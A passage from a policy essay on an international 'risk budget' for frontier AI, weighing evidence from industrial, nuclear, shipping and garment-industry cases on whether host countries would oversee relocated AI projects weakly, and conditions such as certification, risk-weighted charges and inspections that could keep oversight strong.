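The best-known evidence for a higher factor comes from Bhopal, in central India, where about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, escaped from a pesticide factory in December 1984 and killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned 50.9% of the Indian company that ran the factory, and also made the same chemical at a plant in Institute, West Virginia.

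The two plants had different safety standards. Institute had a computerised system to warn of leaks, which Bhopal lacked. At Bhopal, managers had shut down the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, and the tower meant to burn off escaping gas was out of service. The state government had a small team of inspectors for thousands of factories. Union Carbide blamed sabotage and argued that the Indian company was responsible for running the plant.

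This is strong evidence that one parent company can accept very different levels of danger in two countries. It is weaker evidence of how large the difference is, because a single disaster isn't enough to estimate how much more likely a disaster was at one plant than at the other. The American plant wasn't safe either. A leak there in August 1985 sent more than 100 people to hospital.

Ownership is the most useful part of the comparison with Bhopal. A local company ran the plant under a foreign parent, and each could blame the other. A developer that leased a site from an Indian conglomerate would divide responsibility in a similar way. But the Bhopal plant was losing money and its managers were cutting costs, while a frontier project would be one of its developer's most valuable assets.

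### Chips smuggled through Malaysia

A case closer to AI is Malaysia, where trade data are consistent with about $3 billion worth of advanced chips having been smuggled through the country. That figure is inferred, since the data can't show what happened to each server.

Documented cases are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of $3 billion, but C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only chips named in the documents. It also describes a Singaporean company, Megaspeed, that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and may have owners with ties to China. Even Epoch AI's broader estimate of smuggling into China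 takes its evidence of diverted chips largely from indictments and press reports.

A government that loses track of servers worth billions of dollars will also struggle to verify what the remaining servers are doing. This is directly relevant because India is on the list of transit countries. But the smugglers broke American rules, and the United States also failed to stop the chips. The case is therefore clearer evidence that everyone is bad at tracking hardware than that the factor is above 1.

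Malaysia has also become stricter. Since July 2025 it has required a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, to export high-performance American AI chips (Bloomberg Government, *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling*, 2025). In 2026 its customs officers seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport that shippers had declared as computer components (OECD, *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport*, 2026). A host's oversight can therefore improve within a year or so, at least on a matter the US government cares about, though these measures don't address the safety of the models.

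### One standard inside the company

Many multinationals follow the same internal rules in every country, which would keep the oversight factor close to 1. Dowell, Hart and Yeung found in 2000 that American multinationals with one strict environmental standard worldwide had higher market values than those that followed looser local rules. Well-managed companies may be both more valuable and more careful, so the standard itself might not have raised their value. The finding still shows that a company can keep strict standards in poorer countries without obvious harm to its value.

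Frontier developers have better reasons than most companies to keep the same safety standards in every country. Customers in Germany and India use the same model weights, so a developer would gain little from testing a model less carefully if it was trained on chips in Gujarat. Its safety team would probably stay in California. Physical security is easier to vary, because the company can buy better guards and equipment for one building than for another.

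A common standard keeps the factor low but doesn't necessarily make any project safe. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. If a developer tests poorly everywhere, moving its project may add little risk, but the risk will be too high in both countries.

### The UAE's nuclear regulator

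A country can also build strong oversight for an industry it has never had. The UAE set up its Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation in 2009, before it had a reactor. The authority hired experienced foreigners, including its first director general, a former senior official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel in an agreement with the United States.

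The regulator was willing to hold up a project that the government badly wanted. The first reactor at Barakah was due to start in 2017, but the operator's staff needed more preparation, and the regulator did not grant an operating licence until February 2020. All four reactors were running by 2024.

This shows that a new host need not be lax. The timing is less encouraging, because more than ten years passed between the regulator's founding and the first operating licence, while the first buildings of Stargate UAE will have taken less than two. The nuclear regulator could also draw on decades of foreign practice and South Korea's experience with the same type of reactor, whereas no country has a mature system for regulating frontier AI that a new host could copy. Nigeria would find it much harder than the UAE to pay for foreign experts, and India would have to attract them away from developers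 that pay extremely well.

### Whether states would loosen rules to compete

The comparison so far assumes that each government's rules are fixed, but a host might weaken its rules to win a project. According to the theory of a regulatory race to the bottom, a state that loosens its rules gains investment while other states bear part of the harm. Rivals then have to loosen theirs too, and all of them end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a United Nations University essay, Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to places with fewer rules, but he gives no example of one that has.

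*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) finds this kind of competition between the United States and China, where each government treats safety rules as a disadvantage against the other. In 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and China dropped a plan for blanket licensing from its 2023 rules on generative AI while keeping strict controls on content. This is good evidence that rivalry can weaken rules, but it doesn't show that companies moved in response, because both governments were mainly trying to help developers they already had.

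Abiri argues that the fear behind such deregulation is mistaken and that investment tends to flow towards regulated markets. This claim is too confident for frontier AI. Part of its support comes from environmental research, and the small average effects found there are a poor guide to industries that move easily.

The opposite theory, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect, is that large markets export strict rules. A company that wants European customers has to meet European standards, and often finds it cheaper to meet them everywhere. The theory works best when a regulator targets customers, who can't easily move, and when a company can't split its product into a strict version and a lax one. Testing a frontier model fits both conditions fairly well, but securing a data centre doesn't, because each site can have its own level of protection. A model that the developer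 never sells may also not be subject to European rules.

CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains why American and European rules look alike. The same companies, researchers and campaigners helped write both, and a 2023 American executive order came before the most important European provisions. CSIS also notes that people from the Global South were largely absent. India, Indonesia and Nigeria therefore had little part in shaping the common standard and have less reason to adopt it automatically.

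Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, expect neither theory to prove fully correct. They argue that governments and companies have to balance two problems caused by differences between national rules. Companies can choose the laxest state (regulatory arbitrage), but they also have to comply with many separate systems. These problems may push countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules in clubs, although national rivalry works against this. They base the argument on the history of competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing, so it is more a prediction about AI than a finding.

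There is little direct evidence for AI. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU over its planned AI law, then said within days that it had no plans to go. According to Abiri, Anthropic told the US government in 2025 that energy shortages might force American developers overseas, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. Electricity is therefore the companies' best-documented reason for looking abroad, and regulation is less well documented. Among the candidate hosts, Indonesia is the clearest case of pressure to keep rules light. Juwita describes large American technology companies as pressing its government over its draft rules. India, by contrast, plans to introduce a regulatory framework.

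A per-capita budget would change a host's incentives too. Suppose looser rules bring a government a benefit of b and add D to the world's expected harm. A government that cares only about its own people will loosen them if

b > D × p / P

where p / P is its fraction of the world's population. Its risk share is the same fraction of the budget, so the states with the most room to offer also have the most people to lose. For the same added harm, India would need a benefit more than four times as large as the United States would, and about 250 times as large as Singapore would. This is some reassurance about what India's government would want, but it won't help if officials lack the skill to supervise a project or don't believe in the danger.

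The strength of oversight also depends on the size of the projects. If they are so large that only India and China have room for one, India could keep its rules strict without losing American projects to another host. If they are smaller, developers would have more hosts to choose from and could play governments off against each other.

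## Conditions that could keep oversight from weakening

A risk-budget treaty could attach conditions to the use of a share, so that a host state gains little by loosening its rules. The most useful conditions would be certification of the host's oversight and a charge based on each project's real risk. Both depend on someone inspecting the site. The developer's home state, its chip and cloud suppliers, and its customers' governments could each cover part of what the host misses. The aviation, shipping and clothing industries have used versions of these ideas, but no government has tried certification or real-risk charging on frontier AI.

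### Certifying the host

Under a certification rule, a state could host projects on its risk share only after an international body had approved its oversight. A detailed plan for such a body comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify states, which would go on regulating their own developers. The plan contains no risk shares, but they would fit into it easily:

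1. Governments agree on a minimum standard, with advice from companies and outside experts.
2. Each state passes laws that meet it. In the plan's example, states license large training projects, the companies that run them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips.
3. The organisation audits the laws and the state's ability to enforce them.
4. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They may also refuse to sell those states chips.
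5. A state that doesn't impose these bans loses its own certificate.

The last step addresses a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a violator takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to the others. Here domestic law already requires the punishment, so a government would have to make an effort not to impose it. But Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could break down if a few countries with big markets left.

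Aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits each state's aviation regulator. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's regulator falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues report that worldwide accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of the decline, so the figures are weak evidence of the audits' effect.

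Money laundering controls are a more direct test of whether audits change what governments do. The Financial Action Task Force audits states and publicly lists those with weak controls. According to Trager and colleagues, 36% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2012 and 76% in 2022. This suggests that the threat of being listed can change laws, though it doesn't show that criminals launder less money.

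A state could pass the right laws and then enforce them lazily. The task force tries to catch this by also grading results, and AI auditors could do the same, for example by staging a break-in at a data centre to see whether the host's inspectors had prepared for it. The problem with the import ban is harder to fix, because a software company can build an uncertified model into its product without telling anyone, whereas an aircraft lands at a known airport.

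The host's main burden is the time and money needed to build a regulator. The UAE's nuclear authority took more than ten years to issue its first operating licence. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation monitor developers for any state that asks, while the state keeps the power to punish. Nigeria could get competent monitoring this way much sooner than by training its own experts, although its courts and police would still have to act on what the monitors found.

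The treaty could also require states to hold a certificate to host frontier AI development, but not to sell their risk shares. Nigeria would then lose very little by failing the audit, because it could still sell its share to a certified state.

### Charging by real risk

A certificate gives a state that barely passes the same rights as one with excellent oversight. The treaty could instead make a project use up more of the share where oversight is weaker:

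share used = booked risk × k

Here k is the oversight factor. In the earlier example, projects with a factor of 2 filled an idle 40% of the budget and raised real risk to 1.4 times the limit. If each project uses up twice its booked risk instead, the idle part has room for projects with a booked risk of only 0.2 times the budget. Their real risk is 0.4, and the total is

0.6 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.0

The same holds for any factor, as long as the estimate is right. India's 17.8% share shows what the charge would mean for a host when each project has a booked risk of 5%.

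| Oversight factor | Share used by each project (% of the budget) | Projects India can host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 1.33 | 6.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 |

India could host all three projects only with a factor of about 1.18 or less, so better oversight would let it host more of the industry. If it could sell its leftover share at the invented price of $1 billion a point, cutting the factor from 2 to 1.33 would be worth about $3.3 billion for each project it hosted. A host that relaxed its rules to attract developers would use up more of its own risk share.

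Nobody can estimate the factor well, and almost everyone involved would have a stake in the answer. The developer and the host would argue for a low number. States with shares to sell would prefer a high one because it would increase demand, and a home government that wanted to keep the project might too. An independent panel would have to set the figure and hear appeals, probably with little data, since it could not estimate the risk by counting frontier catastrophes.

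A panel could simplify its job by using bands instead of precise estimates. Every new host might start at a factor of 2 and move down as it met specific tests, such as giving inspectors free access or showing that officials could shut a site down within an hour. Banking regulators do something comparable when they require more capital for riskier types of loan. But before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bought large amounts of mortgage securities that had low official risk weights and turned out to be dangerous. Developers would similarly look for hosts whose official factor was too low.

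Even a poor estimate of the factor would help. If the panel charged 1.33 when the true factor was 2, filling the idle part would bring real risk to 1.2 times the budget, which is half the overrun there would be with no charge.

The factor also compares each host only with the developer's home state, so it would never count against an American project in Texas, however badly the United States supervised it. To keep total risk within the budget, the panel would have to compare every site, including those in the developer's home state, with one common standard.

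### Home-state rules that follow the developer

A home state can also apply its own rules to its companies wherever they train models, as California and New York already do to some extent. The United States could go further by letting a developer use India's share only if American inspectors may visit the site and the law protects local technicians who report dangers.

The 1977 US law against bribing foreign officials is a precedent for applying domestic law to companies' conduct abroad, and it has led to very large fines. But prosecutors usually build bribery cases from documents and witnesses long after the event. This kind of enforcement deters some companies, but it is too slow to stop a dangerous training run.

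American officials also can't enter a building in Gujarat without India's permission. The treaty could require India to give it, though India would lose some sovereignty. Trager and colleagues expect this kind of foreign monitoring to be controversial and warn that it could make international certification less attractive. India would gain less from passing the international audit if American inspectors were coming anyway.

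This approach is much less useful once the developer moves its headquarters, and it can't give a foreign site better oversight than the home state is willing to require.

### Conditions set by chip and cloud suppliers

A supplier that rents chips to a developer can see some of what the developer does and can cut off its access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies providing computing power should secure it, keep records of large customers, verify some of what those customers do, and refuse service to customers that break the rules.

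Much of this looks technically possible. Providers already know from billing how much computing a customer uses, and they can probably learn to tell a training run from the everyday running of a finished model. That would help the UAE show that a site was only serving customers and used none of its risk share. Providers could check the size of a project in Mumbai much better than its safety, because they can't currently confirm what data a developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test unless they see its code and data.

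Cloud providers can also act quickly. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a provider can suspend cloud access at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip it has let a company export. If India lost its certificate halfway through a training run, the American cloud company hosting the run could end it that day.

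There are few precedents for such conditions. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for rules requiring American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those training highly capable models, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. The chip rule of November 2026 controls which companies can use a data centre but does not regulate how safely they work. A separate American programme may come closer to setting conditions for hosts. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes how the programme packages chips, infrastructure and sometimes security standards for sale abroad.

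*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would bar states from importing advanced chips unless they have a certified system for regulating frontier AI. Belfield argues that this could work because many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while sensitive nuclear goods have between six and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield admits that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, and algorithms have since reduced it to some extent.

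Foreign companies would probably obey such conditions. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, firms around the world follow American export rules because losing access to the American market could destroy them. This dependence is the main drawback for the host, because a government that controls the chips can add demands unrelated to safety.

Using chip suppliers as regulators also creates problems. Google and Microsoft both develop models and rent out chips, so each would sometimes have to police itself. A developer could also split its work among several providers so that none of them saw a large project. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work will move to less strict places unless many states adopt the same duties, so this remedy requires some of the international agreement it is meant to support.

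### Inspection by the states that buy

Some states have long let foreign owners register ships with little scrutiny. Port states responded by inspecting visiting ships themselves. Since 1982 European maritime authorities have coordinated these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. They rank flags on white, grey and black lists according to how often inspectors detain ships flying them. Ships with badly ranked flags are likely to be inspected more often, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban.

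The lists give shipowners a reason to care how well a flag state does its job, because a detained ship earns nothing. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which mostly register ships for foreign owners, have both been on the white list, so a state can register foreign ships as a business and still keep acceptable standards. The lists don't prove that the inspections produced those standards, since a big registry may also attract newer and better-run ships.

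Port inspections do little about ships that stay away. Many of the old tankers that carry sanctioned oil avoid strict ports and change flags often. Similarly, a developer that kept its most capable model for its own research would be out of reach of its customers' governments.

If a model trained in India is put on sale, Germany could test it before letting German hospitals use it. Testing would catch some dangerous behaviour but not poor security at the training site, because a model's weights don't show whether someone has stolen a copy. To check security, German inspectors would have to visit the site, as American officials do when they inspect foreign airports with flights to the United States.

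The host would then have to receive inspectors from every large market, each with its own checklist, unless the buyers agreed to accept one another's results. Governments are at an early stage of such mutual acceptance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, an international index (2026), rates states on cross-border enforcement, and one of its indicators is only whether a state has signed a cooperation agreement or joint statement that involves AI.

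### Joint international inspection

A single international inspectorate would spare the host these repeated visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a treaty body with the right to inspect sites in every member state, modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Belfield would build up to it, starting with joint tests of models and ending with trial inspections of data centres. Between visits, the inspectorate could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response might mean that a chip was being used for an undeclared training run, which inspectors could detect without seeing any of the developer's work.

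The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a mixed record with inspections. Iraq ran secret nuclear sites that were discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors of relocated AI projects would have an easier task, because the host has to declare a project to use its share for it, and a gigawatt data centre is hard to hide. They would mostly be checking how well a known site was run.

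Developers that relocate would worry more about spying, because inspectors qualified to judge a frontier project can also recognise its most valuable ideas. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave inspection of the leading companies to their own governments, which would act as a firewall between the companies and the international body. This works for an American company in California, but in India the local regulator would itself be foreign to the company, so the arrangement would do little to protect the company's ideas.

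A joint team from the host, the home state and the treaty body might be a reasonable compromise. It could check locks, networks, staff vetting, chip records and the emergency shutdown without reading the code. It would probably find many weaknesses, because Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

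### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

Bangladesh's clothing industry shows how outsiders can add oversight to an industry that has outgrown local inspectors. Quotas under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement had helped bring the industry there. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people.

Within weeks, European clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, which was legally binding, unlike most earlier schemes of its kind. Engineers inspected each factory and wrote a repair plan, and the brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to carry it out. The Accord began with 40 brands and had 220 by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. A group of American companies set up a rival scheme, the Alliance, with looser commitments.

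*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports the Accord's results after nearly five years. Inspectors had found 131,953 hazards in 1,621 factories and confirmed repairs to 97,235 of them, or 74%. At the start, 97% of the factories had gates that could trap workers in a fire, and almost all of those factories had since dealt with them. The Accord had cut off 96 factories, but 1,247 were behind schedule and 823 still lacked a proper fire alarm system.

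The threat of lost orders seems to have been essential. *Does social compliance lead to export upgrading?* (Ahsan and Iqbal, 2025) credits the repairs largely to this threat and describes the state inspectorate as understaffed. *Regulating factory safety in the Bangladeshi garment industry* (James, Miles and colleagues, 2018) likewise concluded that private inspection can improve safety without strong support from public regulators. This is encouraging for a host such as Nigeria, where building a capable regulator could take many years.

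A field experiment, Boudreau's *Multinational enforcement of labor law* (2020), gives cleaner evidence on one part of the rival Alliance's work. It followed 84 factories and had buyers enforce a legal requirement for safety committees in 41 of them, chosen at random. Compliance and safety improved, with no significant loss of efficiency. However, only the better-managed factories improved. Outside pressure may likewise help least in host states that manage oversight badly.

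Two versions of one study give conflicting estimates of how the reforms affected wages. *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) compared garment workers with other workers, in districts with and without many export factories, before and after the disaster. It found that working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, a large change, and that wages rose by about 10%. An earlier draft, *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020), used a different comparison group and found that women's wages had fallen by about 20% after three years. Both versions found that conditions improved, so that result is much more certain than the effect on pay. A rise in the minimum wage in late 2013 also makes the effect of the safety schemes hard to isolate.

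The evidence on jobs is also unsettled. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that the response to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment jobs by 2017 than it would otherwise have had. The 2020 draft reports no noticeable fall in total garment employment, although many factories closed. Both could be right if employment stopped growing, since it had previously grown by an average of 15.5% a year. Some work probably also moved from small subcontractors to larger factories.

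Factories paid for most of the repairs themselves. Meanwhile, Anner found that the price American buyers paid for Bangladeshi trousers fell by 13%. According to LSE Blogs, the government and the exporters' association came to oppose continuing the Accord, and factory managers complained that they got no financial help with expensive improvements. In 2020 the inspections passed to a Bangladeshi council of brands, factory owners and unions. Accidents have become less deadly but haven't stopped. International Accord's *13 Years after Rana Plaza* reports that hundreds of factories still have unrepaired hazards and that at least 16 people died behind locked exits in a fire in Mirpur.

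Inspection would be far cheaper for AI, relative to the size of the industry. The Accord spent $11 million a year and employed about 94 engineers and other staff. Spending the same amount each year to inspect a single gigawatt site would be about 0.03% of the site's construction cost. Frontier AI also has about 20 projects to inspect, compared with the Accord's 1,621 factories.

Inspectors would find it harder to know what to look for. An engineer can see that a fire exit is locked, but experts still disagree about how to tell whether a frontier model is safe. Timing is a more serious problem. Bangladesh got its inspectors after more than a thousand deaths, but a risk budget exists to prevent the kind of catastrophe that might leave nobody in a position to learn from it, so the conditions would have to be in force before the first project moved.

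### Whether conditions take back the equal share

Populous states could object that these conditions would stop them from using the shares they had been given. Rich states would write a standard that their own regulators already met, and India would fail it and be unable to use its share to host AI development. India could still sell the share, but buyers would offer less because they would know India had no other use for it. The states most likely to write the standard are also the likely buyers, so they would benefit from the lower price.

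The history of such rules partly supports the objection. In Bangladesh, foreign companies took the lead in setting the safety standard, and local factories paid most of the cost while their prices fell. Trager and colleagues note that inspections under the nuclear treaty cover only states without nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, people from the Global South had little part in writing today's frontier AI rules.

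One reply is that rich states should pay to help hosts meet the standard. When ICAO found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan's aviation system in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to train its officials, and the country resolved the problem. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes one global framework for testing frontier AI models and another for building capacity and widening access. A levy on sales of shares could provide the money. If shares sold for $1 billion a point, a 1% levy on a five-point share would raise $50 million, more than four times the Accord's yearly budget.

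Training takes time, though, and a state that waits ten years for its certificate loses ten years of hosting. International monitors could cover part of the gap. The treaty could also guarantee a minimum price for the share of any state still working towards a certificate, so the delay wouldn't force it to sell cheaply.

Hosts could also vote on the standard. Trager and colleagues describe several ways to divide power in a body that sets such standards, including weighting votes by GDP and following the IAEA's practice of reserving board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. Both would favour the United States. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, instead gives equal voting power to environmental, social and economic groups. A treaty body could copy this by creating one chamber for states that already host frontier development and another for states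 with unused shares, and requiring both to approve the standard.

A host that badly wanted projects might use its vote to weaken the rules. India has some reason not to, because more than a sixth of the people at risk are Indian. The current hosts might be just as tempted to weaken the rules if they had to meet the same strict standard as everyone else.

The most convincing reply is to apply the same test to the United States and China, because that separates a concern about safety from a wish to keep the industry, but it would also be the hardest to negotiate. The United States would fail any test that required binding national duties on developers or a general power to stop a dangerous project. China would have to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres. If India passed and the United States didn't, certification would push American projects towards India.

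Washington could respond by passing a stronger law, and the bills now before Congress would give it some of the missing powers. Washington could also press for a standard that current American oversight already meets. India could meet that standard with few changes, and the certificate would then do little to make a relocated project safer.
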